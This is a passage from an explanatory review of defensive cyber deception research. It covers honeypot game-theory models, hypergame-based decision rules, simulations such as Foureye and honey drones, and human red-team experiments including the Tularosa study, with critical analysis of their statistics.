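which is positive as long as h is below 15/37, or about 40.5 per cent. The defender loses 10 when an attacker compromises a normal machine, gains 5 from observing an attack on a honeypot, and gains 1 for each normal machine left alone. With 40 per cent honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender averages −4 per machine. With 41 per cent, the attacker withdraws from everything and the defender averages +0.59.

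This sharp threshold depends on the assumption that an attacker loses 22 by attacking a honeypot. If the loss were only 5, 75 per cent of the machines would have to be honeypots to deter the attacker, and if it were zero, no number would be enough. Pawlick and Zhu also warn against stopping just past the threshold. At 41 per cent, a malicious attacker who attacked everything would lose only 0.17 per machine on average, while the defender's payoff would fall by about 4.4.

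The table below uses the same payoffs to show how the attacker's knowledge affects the defender's average payoff per machine. The attacker in the left column believes every machine is real. Pawlick and Zhu's attacker, in the middle column, knows the share of honeypots, and the attacker in the right column can identify every honeypot.

| Share of honeypots | Attacker suspects nothing | Attacker knows the share | Attacker knows which machines |
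|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| 50% | −2.5 | +0.5 | −5 |
| 80% | +2 | +0.2 | −2 |

When 20 per cent of machines are honeypots, the defender loses nothing if the attacker learns that honeypots exist. The attacker still attacks everything, and earns 7.6 per machine instead of the 12 they would earn if they could identify the honeypots. The honeypots therefore reduce the attacker's earnings by 4.4 per machine even when the attacker expects deception. Dilution still works for the same reason, since knowing how many machines are decoys does not help an intruder pick out the real ones.

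Honeypots can reduce an informed attacker's expected profit to zero but no lower, because the attacker can always leave. With 50 per cent honeypots, an unsuspecting attacker loses 3.5 per machine, but one who knows the share withdraws and loses nothing.

### Attackers who test for honeypots

Real attackers can also look for signs that a machine is fake. Pawlick and Zhu describe a test that times instructions known to run more slowly on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that many honeypots use. Such tests make mistakes, so the model gives the attacker a detector that flags a false label with one probability and wrongly flags an honest one with another.

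With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a network that is half honeypots no longer deters the attacker, and the defender's payoff drops from 0.5 to about −2. The defender needs a larger share of honeypots to restore deterrence. With a perfect detector, the attacker attacks every real machine and no honeypots, so both dilution and deterrence disappear.

An attacker's imperfect honeypot detector can still help the defender. When honeypots make up roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the network, an attacker without a detector attacks everything. An attacker with one sometimes withdraws, including from real machines, and the defender gains more from those withdrawals than it loses by observing fewer attacks. The attacker also benefits, because it wastes fewer attacks on honeypots. This result comes from one set of payoffs and error rates, and a defender can hardly count on attackers having a detector of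 just the right quality.

### Should a defender announce its decoys?

The argument for announcing decoys is deterrence, because attackers are not frightened away by decoys they don't suspect. In the table, a defender with 50 per cent honeypots gains 3 points per machine when the attacker learns the share. With 80 per cent, the defender loses 1.8 points when the attacker learns it, because the attacker leaves and the defender can no longer observe attacks on the honeypots. With these payoffs, secrecy is better when honeypots exceed about 69 per cent. Below 40.5 per cent, the announcement makes no difference to an attacker without a detector.

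A research network built to study intruders therefore has good reason to keep quiet about its deception, while a hospital that wants intruders to go elsewhere has more to gain from deterring them.

Other arguments favor secrecy. Pawlick and Zhu cite work by Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) on the advantages of secrecy for a defender who faces an attacker over several periods. An attacker who has heard about decoys also has a reason to test for them. Announcing a capability that works only by surprise, such as a hidden sensor that attackers could easily jam, gives up the secret without catching an intruder. Under the threshold rule, this amounts to using the resource when the stakes are zero, unless the announcement deters enough attacks to be worth the loss.

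The case for announcing also has a gap, because its model assumes the attacker already knows the true share of honeypots. A real attacker has only the defender's word for it, and a company with no honeypots could make the same claim. If companies can make that claim freely, a rational attacker has as much reason to ignore it as to ignore the labels. It becomes credible only if attackers have other evidence, such as having been caught by decoys before. In that case, companies without decoys may benefit from the reputation of those that have them. Experiments can test whether a warning alone changes what people do, and some have told human attackers to expect deception.

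A defender can announce that it uses decoys without identifying them or mentioning its hidden sensors. It then risks losing only the advantage of facing an unsuspecting attacker. It may never have had that advantage against professional intruders, who already know that honeypots exist.

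## What do simulated attacks show, and what if the defender misjudges the attacker?

Most of the models so far assume that the defender knows what the attacker believes. In a real intrusion, the defender has several guesses, all of which may be wrong. Hypergame expected utility is a rule for choosing an action under this uncertainty, and researchers have tested it in large simulations.

### Choosing an action with several guesses

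Russell Vane introduced the rule in 2000 and, in *Planning for Terrorist-Caused Emergencies* (2005), applied it to a fire commander who may be sending crews into an ambush. The rule works equally well for a defender who isn't sure whether an intruder has recognised a decoy.

The defender first lists the states of mind the intruder might be in. For each one, k, the defender estimates its probability, Pₖ, and the probability cₖⱼ that an intruder in that state of mind would take action j. The overall probability of action j is then

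Sⱼ = Σₖ Pₖcₖⱼ

These probabilities give each of the defender's options an expected value, EV. Each option also has a worst case, WC, which is the lowest payoff that any action by the intruder could produce. Hypergame expected utility (HEU) combines the two:

HEU = (1 − g)·EV + g·WC

Here g, between 0 and 1, is the defender's uncertainty about the estimates, which Trencsenyi and colleagues describe as the fear of being outguessed. At g = 0 the defender trusts the estimates completely, and at g = 1 the defender considers only the worst case.

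Suppose a security team has found an intruder and can keep watching or disconnect them. Watching is worth 5 if the intruder goes to a decoy, where the team can study their methods, and −10 if they go to the real database. Disconnecting is worth −1 in either case, because work is lost. The team thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the intruder believes the decoy is real, and that an intruder who believes this would go to it nine times in ten. An intruder who has recognised the decoy would certainly go to the database.

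The chance of a visit to the decoy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so watching has an expected value of 0.72 × 5 − 0.28 × 10 = 0.8. Its hypergame expected utility is

0.8(1 − g) − 10g = 0.8 − 10.8g

Disconnecting is worth −1 whatever g is. The team should therefore watch if g is below 1/6 and disconnect if it is above.

Even a small g can make a bad worst case outweigh a better expected value. In one version of Vane's example, information from guards and cameras suggests that an ambush is unlikely. Sending fire crews straight in then has a slightly higher expected value than sending them cautiously with police and a SWAT team (−1.98 against −2.01), but its worst case is −5 instead of −3, so the commander should send the crews straight in only if g is below about 0.015.

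According to Trencsenyi and colleagues, Vane's analysis suggests that plans chosen with this rule can beat equilibrium play when the player's beliefs about the opponent are accurate. As g rises, the equilibrium strategy becomes the better choice.

### Foureye's simulated intrusion

Vane's planner has to supply a value for g. *Foureye* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) instead calculated it during the game from how long each side had watched the other. The simulated network had 25 web servers, 25 databases and 450 smaller connected devices, plus 75 honeypots that the defender could switch on. The attacker could see only neighbouring machines and had to capture them one after another to reach valuable data.

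The intrusion went through the six stages from reconnaissance to exfiltration. Each side had eight strategies, with costs from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Attack strategy | Cost | Defence strategy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the network | 1 | Firewall | 1 |
| Trick a user, for example by phishing | 3 | Patch software | 2 |
| Spread malware from captured machines | 3 | Replace encryption keys | 3 |
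| Flood a machine with requests | 3 | Evict all captured machines | 3 |
| Exploit an unknown software flaw | 1 | Honeypots | 3 |
| Break encryption | 3 | False information about weaknesses | 1 |
| Use a fake identity | 2 | Fake keys | 2 |
| Exfiltrate data | 3 | Hide some network links | 2 |

The last four defences are deceptive. Each stage is a subgame with its own options. During reconnaissance, for instance, the attacker can only monitor, and the defender can use the firewall or hide links. The attacker always knows the current stage, but the defender knows it with probability 1 − g and otherwise chooses from all eight defences.

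The attacker's uncertainty is

g = 1 − exp(−0.8d/T)

where T is how long the attacker has monitored the network. Without deception, d = 1. With it, d = 1 + (1 − a)c, where c is the cost of the deceptive defence and a, which is at most 0.5, is the attacker's chance of detecting deception. At T = 1 without deception, g is 0.55. If the defender uses honeypots against an attacker with a = 0.5, then d = 2.5 and g is 0.86. At T = 10, the two values are 0.08 and 0.18. The defender's uncertainty also falls with time, and is higher against an attacker who is good at detecting deception.

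A new attacker arrives whenever the previous one steals data and leaves, or the defender evicts them. The network fails when captured machines account for a third of its total importance, or when evictions leave only half of the original machines.

Wan and colleagues ran the game with and without the deceptive defences, each time with the two sides either uncertain or perfectly informed about each other's strategies. Runs without deception had all ended by about round 80. Networks with deception lasted much longer, and longest when both sides were uncertain. That version also had the highest detection rate and the highest cost per round for both the attacker and the defender.

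### Why did the networks with deception last longer?

Besides deception, the two groups differed in how the defender handled detected intruders. With the deceptive defences, the defender let them stay on less critical machines to collect information about their methods. Without the deceptive defences, the defender evicted every machine that the detector flagged. Evicted machines never came back, and losing half of the machines counted as failure.

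The detector started with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it checks every machine once a round and the defender evicts everything it flags, false alarms alone will remove half the network in about 69 rounds, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The runs without deception ended at close to that point. Much of the gain in lifetime may therefore come from evicting fewer healthy machines, which a defender could do without deception.

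Detection improves in the simulation because the model adds one to the detector's count of correct detections in each monitoring interval when the defender uses deception. This increment is an assumption, based on the idea that deception yields information about attacks. If the detector started with nine attacks detected and one missed, ten such intervals would cut its miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent. The simulation cannot show whether real honeypots would improve a real detector at that rate.

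The attacker's higher costs have two sources. The first is that a defender using deception tolerates intruders. Attackers who stay inside the network can use expensive strategies, while those outside mostly just monitor, which costs 1, so the average cost would rise even if nobody were confused. The second is uncertainty, which is more fairly tested by comparing the two versions with deception, because the defender tolerates intruders in both. Attackers' costs were higher when the players were uncertain than when they were perfectly informed, so within this model uncertainty does lead to costlier choices. Attackers also expected higher payoffs with deception than without it, because they had more opportunities inside, which is a poor basis for deterrence.

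The payoffs also depend heavily on the costs in the table. The attacker's payoff simplifies to

2I − 1 + D − A

where I is the impact of the attack, D is the cost of the defence and A is the cost of the attack. The defender's payoff is the negative of this. Impact is an average over all 500 machines, so capturing one machine changes the payoff by at most 0.04, whereas choosing a strategy one step cheaper changes it by 1. Both sides therefore tend to choose what is cheap. Wan and colleagues report that attackers with access to the network often exploited unknown flaws, which the model prices at 1, while phishing costs 3. In practice, unknown flaws are scarce and phishing emails are cheap to send.

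This also explains the odd result that the defender's hypergame expected utility was lowest in the version where the network survived longest. In this model, a defender who maximises that utility is mostly saving money and may therefore choose a worse defence.

### Honey drones

A defender that learns from results can rely less on payoffs written by hand. In *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined Vane's rule with a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

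In their simulation, 15 drones survey a square area, 750 metres on each side, divided into 25 cells. An attacker on the ground can flood up to five drones per round with traffic, which may make them crash. The attacker chooses targets by signal strength, because a strong signal makes an attack more reliable and saves energy. Five honey drones therefore transmit more strongly than the others and run vulnerable software. When one is attacked, it reports which network port the attacker is using, and the fleet's leader changes the ports on the working drones.

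The defender chooses from ten signal levels. A strong signal keeps the fleet connected but attracts attacks and drains batteries. A learning system usually starts by trying levels at random, which wastes time when an attack is already under way. Wan and colleagues first ran a player that used only hypergame expected utility and recorded how often it chose each level. They used those frequencies to weight the neural network's early choices, and training then adjusted those choices.

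They compared this system with honey drones at a fixed signal level and with three setups that had no honey drones: an intrusion detection system, ContainerDrone (which stops providing services when an attack uses too many resources), and no defence. The attackers used a fixed strategy, hypergame expected utility, learning, or the combined method. They ran each scenario 100 times.

The combined method completed up to twice as much of the mission as the defences without honey drones. Against the fixed attacker, it covered more than 95 per cent of the area. It generally used less energy than ContainerDrone, whose protected drones hovered over the area without doing any work. The attacker using hypergame expected utility did more damage than the other attackers. Mission performance fell as the number of drones the attacker could target rose to about five, then stayed roughly level.

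Honey drones at a fixed signal level also did well, so the decoys produced part of the benefit. But some of that benefit came from honey drones relaying messages and keeping the fleet connected, rather than from deception. A simulation that instead added five relays that did not attract attackers would show how much the lure contributed.

The comparison among the honey-drone systems is more informative because they use the same kind of fleet and face the same attackers. After about 60 rounds of training, the combined method did at least as well as learning alone, which did at least as well as hypergame expected utility alone, and the fixed signal came last. Simulations can establish such a ranking under stated conditions, and changing one condition at a time can show which ones affect it, but they cannot show how often a real attacker would choose a honey drone. Wan and colleagues did not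 test the system on physical drones, and they caution that its settings would not transfer directly to real ones.

They also point out that the system estimates the attacker's uncertainty by assuming it knows when the attacker started observing the fleet and for how long, though a real defender may know neither.

### What does a wrong estimate cost?

The earlier models have the same difficulty. Kulkarni and Fu's guarantees for decoys, for example, hold only if the attacker has the misperception that the model assumes. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) concludes that an automated deception system will probably need to represent the attacker's incorrect view of the network. The system has to infer that view from the attacker's actions.

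The security team example shows how much an error can matter. Let x be the true probability that the intruder takes the decoy for real. Watching is worth 13.5x − 10 on average, which is better than disconnecting if x is above 2/3. The team estimated x at 0.8 and chose to watch. That decision is still right if x is 0.7, but if x is 0.5, watching is worth −3.25, and disconnecting would have limited the loss to 1.

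A larger g would have protected the team, but a team that is confident in a wrong estimate will set g low. This situation hardly arises in Foureye, where a player who is certain about the opponent's strategy is correct and one who is uncertain picks at random. The simulation therefore tests the harm from ignorance, but not the harm from a confident mistake about the opponent.

*Defensive Deception in a Hypergame* (Dixit, Cho and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier, smaller model to compare players who learned about their opponent's strategy with players who didn't. Learning helped the defender more than the attacker, because deception kept the attacker uncertain. Deception was more useful when the players did not learn. Dixit and colleagues also stress that accurate payoff estimates are critical, since players act on the estimates rather than the true values.

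A defender who might have misjudged the attacker can plan for the worst case, as in the soccer model of hidden actions and, in part, Vane's rule. This is safe, but it may give up much of the benefit of deceiving an attacker who really is confused.

Another response is to vary the assumed error. *Alert-Driven Active Defense for IoT-Enabled CBTC Systems Using Bayesian Hypergame Modeling* (2026), on train-control networks, represents the attacker's misperception as a number from 0 (perfect information) to 1. It also allows for a defender who underestimates how far the intruder has got. A defender could use such a scale to find the value at which a planned deception stops being worthwhile, but would still need evidence to choose the right value for a particular intruder.

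*Co-ADAM* (2026) drops the unrealistic assumption that attackers know the defender's strategy and always respond optimally. Its simulated attacker and defender learn together, and the attacker can become more sceptical over time. However, the defender is still training against an attacker whose learning method the researchers chose. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) calculates the chance that an attacker will engage with a decoy from the attacker's belief, scepticism, experience and reconnaissance, and the decoy's quality. The model is still conceptual, and experiments have not yet provided values for its parameters.

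### Models fitted to attackers' choices

Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to get those numbers from people. Much of this work uses the insider attack game, which *SpeedyIBL* (2021) describes. The player sees six computers and, for each one, the possible gain, the possible loss and the probability that a defender is monitoring it. The player chooses a computer, receives a message about whether it is monitored, which may be false, and then attacks or withdraws. An attack gains points if the computer is unmonitored and loses points otherwise. Withdrawing scores zero.

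False warnings can protect unmonitored computers. Suppose the defender monitors 30 per cent of the computers, and a player gains 5 points for attacking an unmonitored computer but loses 5 for attacking a monitored one. Without warnings, an attack gains 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points on average, so a rational player always attacks and succeeds 70 times in 100. Now suppose that, for every 100 computers, the defender gives a warning on all 30 monitored ones and on 30 of the 70 unmonitored ones. A player who sees a warning has an even chance of being caught and gains nothing on average by attacking. A rational player would withdraw after a warning if there were slightly fewer false warnings, but would attack anyway if there were slightly more. Players who withdraw after every warning succeed only about 40 times in 100.

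This calculation fails if people ignore warnings. A player who attacks after half the warnings succeeds about 55 times in 100, so the false warnings protect only half as many computers as planned. *Towards Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment with a defence of this kind, in which people attacked far more often than perfectly rational players would.

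Instance-based learning theory explains such choices through memory. People remember what happened in similar situations and give more weight to outcomes they recall easily, especially recent ones. In a simplified version, the weight of a memory is one divided by the square root of its age in rounds. A player who ignored a warning and won 5 points one round ago, and lost 5 four rounds ago, gives these memories weights of 1 and 0.5. The remembered value of attacking is

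(1 × 5 − 0.5 × 5) / 1.5 ≈ 1.7

The player attacks again, even though the plain average is zero. According to *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, this type of model accurately reproduces people's attack decisions and shows how memory can produce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

A defender with such a model could choose messages to suit each attacker's experience instead of treating every attacker as perfectly rational. Uncertainty in the information available during an attack had weakened earlier signalling defences, so Cranford, Ou and colleagues (2023) designed a method called Confusion Signaling to allow for it. They tried it on a cognitive model and human players.

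A defence optimised for the wrong kind of attacker may work no better than a random one. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* compared disguises for machines that were calculated to be optimal with disguises chosen at random, with 15 participants playing the attacker in each group. Attackers facing the calculated disguises appeared to launch more successful attacks, and the two groups' total scores did not differ. Participants tended to prefer safe gains, which the algorithm had not allowed for. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the calculated disguises.

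Cognitive models have the advantage of being based on observed choices rather than researchers' assumptions about behaviour. But players in the insider attack game know the odds that each computer is monitored. An intruder on a company network has to guess those odds, and a defender fitting a model to that intruder may see only a few decisions before the attack ends.

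## Do decoys slow down skilled human attackers?

Unlike a player in the insider attack game, a professional intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network, but may also be experienced enough to recognise decoys that would fool other people. To find out whether decoys hinder such attackers, researchers have hired some to attack test networks.

### The Tularosa study

The largest of these experiments, the Tularosa study, ran mostly in 2017. More than 130 red teamers each attacked their own copy of a simulated company network (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, *The Tularosa Study*). The network had 50 real machines, half running Windows and half Linux, along with 130 user accounts and log files that staff had filled with plausible activity. Some red teamers also faced 50 decoys. The decoys replied to scans almost exactly as real machines did, but every attempt to log in to or break into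 one failed.

The researchers told each tester to act as a member of a stealthy, long-term hacking group that already had a foothold in the network. The testers had one day to gather as much useful information as they could without spoiling later operations. The researchers warned some testers that "there may be deception on the network". This gave four groups, with decoys present or absent and testers warned or not.

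Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed first-day data from 123 of the 139 participants. They excluded two sessions with data or timing problems and one person who did not meet the entry criteria. The testers had worked in cyber security for about eight years on average, including about four breaking into networks.

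### Less progress in a day

The table shows three measures of progress. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, and the researchers left several real machines open to it. The alerts come from running the recorded traffic through an intrusion detection system.

| Group | Testers | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts on real machines (average) | Valuable files taken (total) | Testers who took any |
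|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 180 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 63 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 60 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 31 | 2 |

On all three measures, testers who faced no decoys and had no warning got furthest, and those who faced decoys and had a warning got least far. The difference in reported exploits between testers with and without decoys has a p-value of .011, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the decoys had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below .05. The p-value for the difference in stolen files is just above that threshold, at .055.

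Testers with decoys on their network also targeted fewer real machines, 22.78 on average against 31.98 for those without, and sent about a quarter less data to them. One administrator account on the real machines was useful for moving further into the network. According to Ferguson-Walter, 53 per cent of the testers with neither decoys nor a warning tried to use it, compared with 25 per cent of those with both.

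Detection was the most consistent result. Every tester who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The first alert came after about 21 minutes on average for unwarned testers and 12 minutes for warned ones. The alerts came early largely because most attackers begin by scanning, and a scan of the whole network touches every decoy on it. Nobody was defending the network, so the study cannot show how often a security team would have acted on the alert in time.

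The study could not test deterrence either, because its testers were under contract to attack for a day. A criminal who met the same failures could have moved on to another company.

### How far to trust the numbers

Some of the printed figures conflict. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give an average of 1.4 reported exploits for all testers with decoys, which cannot be right if the two groups averaged 2.3 and 1.9. The p-values for real machines targeted and for use of the administrator account are printed as below .01 and .0034, but the test statistics correspond to about .03 in both cases. The differences would still be significant, but less strongly. In a later summary, Ferguson-Walter reports that decoys cut successful uses of EternalBlue by 65 per cent. The counts in the 2021 paper show a fall of 35 per cent per tester, and the paper reports no significant difference between the groups.

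The most widely quoted result is that 52 per cent of the commands containing a network address named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so an attacker choosing at random would have produced almost the same figure. Even that figure may be too high. If the 710 commands naming decoys made up 52 per cent of the total, the 60 testers typed only about 1,365 commands containing an address, or 23 each. Only about 11 of each tester's commands would then have named real machines, too few for the average of 22.78 real machines named per tester.

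The numbers are consistent if 22.78 is the average number of *commands* naming real machines, as the paper's summary labels it. The 60 testers would then have typed about 1,367 such commands, and 710 is 52 per cent of 1,367. On this reading, decoys received 34 per cent of all commands, close to their 35 per cent share of network packets. Each tester would have typed about 35 commands in total, against 32 without decoys, so the decoys would have diverted effort without changing the total much.

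If progress depended only on the number of commands aimed at real machines, work that took ten hours without decoys would take about fourteen with them (31.98 / 22.78 ≈ 1.4). If testers had chosen at random among 50 real machines and 50 decoys, the same work would have taken twenty hours. The fourteen-hour figure is only an illustration, because the study did not measure how long testers needed to finish a fixed task.

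The number of measures is a further reason for caution. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues list about 20 differences, nearly all of them significant, and leave out non-significant comparisons between groups for lack of space. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The measures in this study are not independent, because a tester who fails to break into a machine will also steal fewer files from it. Many of the results point the same way, which chance alone would rarely produce with independent measures but could produce more easily with related ones.

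Choices made during the analysis also affected the results. In her doctoral thesis, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, Ferguson-Walter (2020) compared the same testers' reported exploits and got a p-value of .076 instead of .011. In both analyses, someone had to read the testers' chat messages and decide which ones described a success. For a comparison of keystrokes, which gave a p-value of .047, experts removed 16 testers whose recordings looked incomplete.

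The researchers also put most people who attended on the same days into the same group. A slow start to one session, or a conversation among its members over lunch, would affect a whole block of testers. Statistical tests that treat the 123 people as independent therefore make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

There is little reason to doubt that the decoys hindered the testers. Testers who faced decoys did worse at almost every stage, from launching attacks to taking files, and reported far fewer exploits. The size of the effect outside the laboratory is much less certain. The testers had a day for work that more than half of them said usually takes a week or longer, and they faced no consequences if caught. A real intruder has more time to study a suspicious machine and more reason to be careful.

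The decoys were also basic. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect attackers to waste more time on more realistic decoys that allow logins. That is plausible, but such decoys also give attackers more to inspect.

### What did the warning change?

Among testers with decoys on their network, those warned about deception set off the first alert nine minutes sooner than those who weren't. They also chose twice as many decoys to attack in Metasploit, a standard attack tool (3.42 against 1.7). Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception. One tester in that group wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

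Warning testers about the deception did not help them find it. Warned testers misidentified 45 per cent more machines than unwarned testers did, for example by taking a real machine for a decoy. Only one tester in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

But fewer of the warned testers tried to log in to a decoy: 11 of 30, compared with 22 of the 30 unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the warned group made less progress. Taken alone, the result would also fit testers who had learned to avoid decoys, as the thesis notes. Both explanations could be true. The warned testers also launched fewer EternalBlue attacks on real machines, so they may have backed away from anything suspicious.

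Unwarned testers tended to keep retrying failed attacks, seeing about 104 EternalBlue failure messages each, while the other three groups averaged between 33 and 39. With no reason to suspect the machines, they often blamed themselves or their tools. The warning may therefore have shifted wasted effort from repeating failed attacks to hunting for fakes. Warned testers also interacted less with each decoy, which supports the earlier case for secrecy on a research network.

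Warning attackers about decoys without deploying any would be the least expensive form of deception. The 28 testers who received such a warning reported fewer successful exploits than the control group (4.8 against 8.4) and took fewer files, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some testers did believe the warning. One complained of spending most of the day going down "rabbit holes" in a network "filled with deception", although it contained no decoys.

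Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy. Real networks are full of misnamed machines and half-finished repairs that a suspicious attacker could mistake for traps. The experiment also differs from the public announcements discussed earlier because the warning came from researchers, whom the testers had little reason to distrust.

Even the unwarned testers had some reason to be suspicious. Before travelling to the study, everyone received a document explaining that the exercise would measure how well defensive software worked. This may have narrowed the gap between the warned and unwarned groups.

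Senft (2023), in *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, analyzed the study's network traffic and also concluded that decoys work better when attackers know that deception is present. That analysis used the same testers, so it does not replicate the finding. Senft also found that technical experience was key to explaining why testers behaved differently.

### The pilot with three red teamers

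The idea of warning attackers came from the case study mentioned earlier, in which a red team attacked four times, about six months apart, and explained their thinking aloud. In the first attack, the team was unsuspecting and decoys drew most of their exploits. One member said, "I might have done something dumb," when a reliable attack failed.

Before the second attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. The team then avoided the Windows XP machines, which had fooled them before, and concentrated on Windows 7. This did not help, because there were real machines and decoys running each system. Ferguson-Walter suggests that a defender could use this reaction to protect old machines that the defender cannot patch or replace, since wary attackers may take an obviously vulnerable machine for bait.

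The third time, the researchers told the team that the network had decoys, but they had removed them all. The team spent much of its time looking for decoys and confidently labelled real machines as fakes. Ferguson-Walter gives the example of a Windows 7 computer that belonged to a real user. The team had decided that the user did not exist, and when the computer behaved normally, one member praised the quality of the disguise. The team never worked out that the network had no decoys.

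Before the last attack, the team received the decoy system's user guide and marketing material. They still found the decoys harder to spot than they had expected, but they now knew what set off an alert. They avoided detection by using older, slower techniques and by not sending packets across the network, but this delayed them further.

The pilot had no control group and used the same three people each time, so what they learned in one attack could carry over to the next. It still helps show the difference between knowing that decoys exist and knowing how they work. Testers in the Tularosa study learned from the warning only that decoys existed, so the results do not show that a defender could safely publish how they work.

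The thesis treats the team's mistakes as cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors of judgement. Confirmation bias led them to look for evidence that a suspicious machine was fake and overlook evidence that it was real. The sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because of the effort spent on it, may explain why they kept returning to machines they had already judged to be decoys.

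Ferguson-Walter and her colleagues then looked for signs of such biases in the Tularosa testers' messages and reports. They found the fewest in the control group and the most among warned testers who faced decoys. But warned testers had more reason to write about deception, so the counts may partly reflect what the testers chose to write about.

### Other tests of decoys and disguises

The Moonraker study tested deception inside a computer instead of across a network. Software intercepted certain commands and returned false results. The attackers, computer specialists who did not know about the deception, had to carry out six techniques in sequence to complete their task. A control group did the same task without deception.

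Ferguson-Walter reports that significantly fewer of the deceived participants finished, and that a smaller proportion of their commands succeeded. Those who finished took significantly longer than finishers in the control group. Participants also spent 3.5 times as long trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines.

This is more direct evidence of delay than Tularosa provides, because the task had a definite end. The finishing times may understate the effect. If the deception stopped weaker participants from finishing, those who did finish were slower despite probably being more capable.

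Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, tested whether it helps to use what they call two-sided deception, which disguises the real machines as well as the honeypots. The 48 participants had passed a test of basic security knowledge but were not professional hackers. They had an hour to steal files from a simulated network of 20 real machines and 20 honeypots, and were told that the defenders might use deception.

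For 14 participants, the honeypots had their usual giveaways, such as an obsolete operating system and slow replies. Another 13 faced disguised honeypots, and 21 faced a network where the real machines were disguised too. Both groups facing disguises aimed a significantly larger share of their attacks at honeypots than the group on the undisguised network. The share was highest when both honeypots and real machines were disguised, but not significantly higher than when only the honeypots were (p = .25).

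The disguises did not measurably change participants' scores, which rewarded attacks on real machines and penalised attacks on honeypots. They also did not significantly change the share of successful attacks that hit honeypots. Aggarwal and colleagues report that attackers stole more files from disguised honeypots, but the overall difference had a p-value of .053, and neither disguise differed significantly from the undisguised network.

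The increase in attempted attacks could have happened without anyone being deceived, because the researchers changed how often attacks succeeded as part of the disguise. Attacks on undisguised honeypots always succeeded, while attacks on disguised ones succeeded 40 per cent of the time, so an attacker who kept trying would need an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed against a disguised honeypot. Attacks on real machines succeeded 40 per cent of the time without a disguise and 80 per cent with one.

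Suppose an attacker picks machines at random and keeps trying until each attack works. On the undisguised network, they make one attempt per honeypot and 2.5 per real machine, so 29 per cent of their attempts go to honeypots. Disguising the honeypots raises this to 50 per cent, and disguising the real machines too raises it to 67 per cent. Retries alone could therefore produce the pattern that Aggarwal and colleagues found, even if the disguises did not affect which machines people chose. More failed attempts would still take up an attacker's time, but a defender could cause the same delay without disguising anything.

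Researchers have also measured the appeal of decoys without building a network. In *Honeyquest* (2024), Kahlhofer and colleagues asked 47 people to look at items such as file listings and web traffic and mark what they would exploit and what they thought was a trap. The items covered 25 deception techniques and 19 genuine weaknesses. When deception was present, people were on average about 22 per cent less likely to find a genuine weakness. Researchers have since given the questionnaire's tasks to language models. A questionnaire like this can compare many decoys quickly, but it cannot show how long a decoy would delay an attacker who had started interacting with it.

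### Designing decoys around attackers' biases

If biases make decoys more effective, a defender might design decoys to trigger those biases. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funds work on this through its ReSCIND programme. Ferguson-Walter, who managed the programme, describes its aim in IARPA's *Using Psychology to ReSCIND Cyberattacks* as imposing "cyber-penalties of wasted time and effort" on attackers.

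*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the programme's largest experiments. Between July 2024 and March 2025, 61 people who had passed a hacking test each spent two days attacking a simulated small business. The network had 38 machines, and 13 of them were on a workable route to the most valuable data.

For 41 of the participants, the researchers planted what they call triggers. One was a file with a tempting name, and another was a set of ordinary accounts named to look like administrators' accounts. A third was a note, supposedly from an earlier intruder, that offered passwords as a quick but risky alternative to a slower attack. The researchers designed the note to exploit loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by making the slower option feel like a loss of time. The other 20 participants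 attacked the same network without triggers.

In the second round of the experiment, participants with triggers aimed 49.5 per cent of their commands at machines on the route, compared with 67.8 per cent for the control group (p = .003). They also set off more alerts on one early machine. Of the three groups, the control group got furthest into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = .0495) and most participants never got past the second of twelve stages.

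The control group took part in November and December 2024, after the first trigger group and before the second, so the researchers did not assign people to conditions at the same time. Of the 64 people scheduled for the control group and the second trigger group, 42 finished. Differences between the groups in who turned up or stayed could explain part of the result.

The individual triggers had mixed effects. The false administrator accounts did not noticeably change how participants used such accounts. A command that unexpectedly closed the attacker's session did not lead to more logins. A password-protected decoy was associated with fewer alerts instead of more. Beltz and colleagues acknowledge that triggers close together on the same machine are hard to tell apart.

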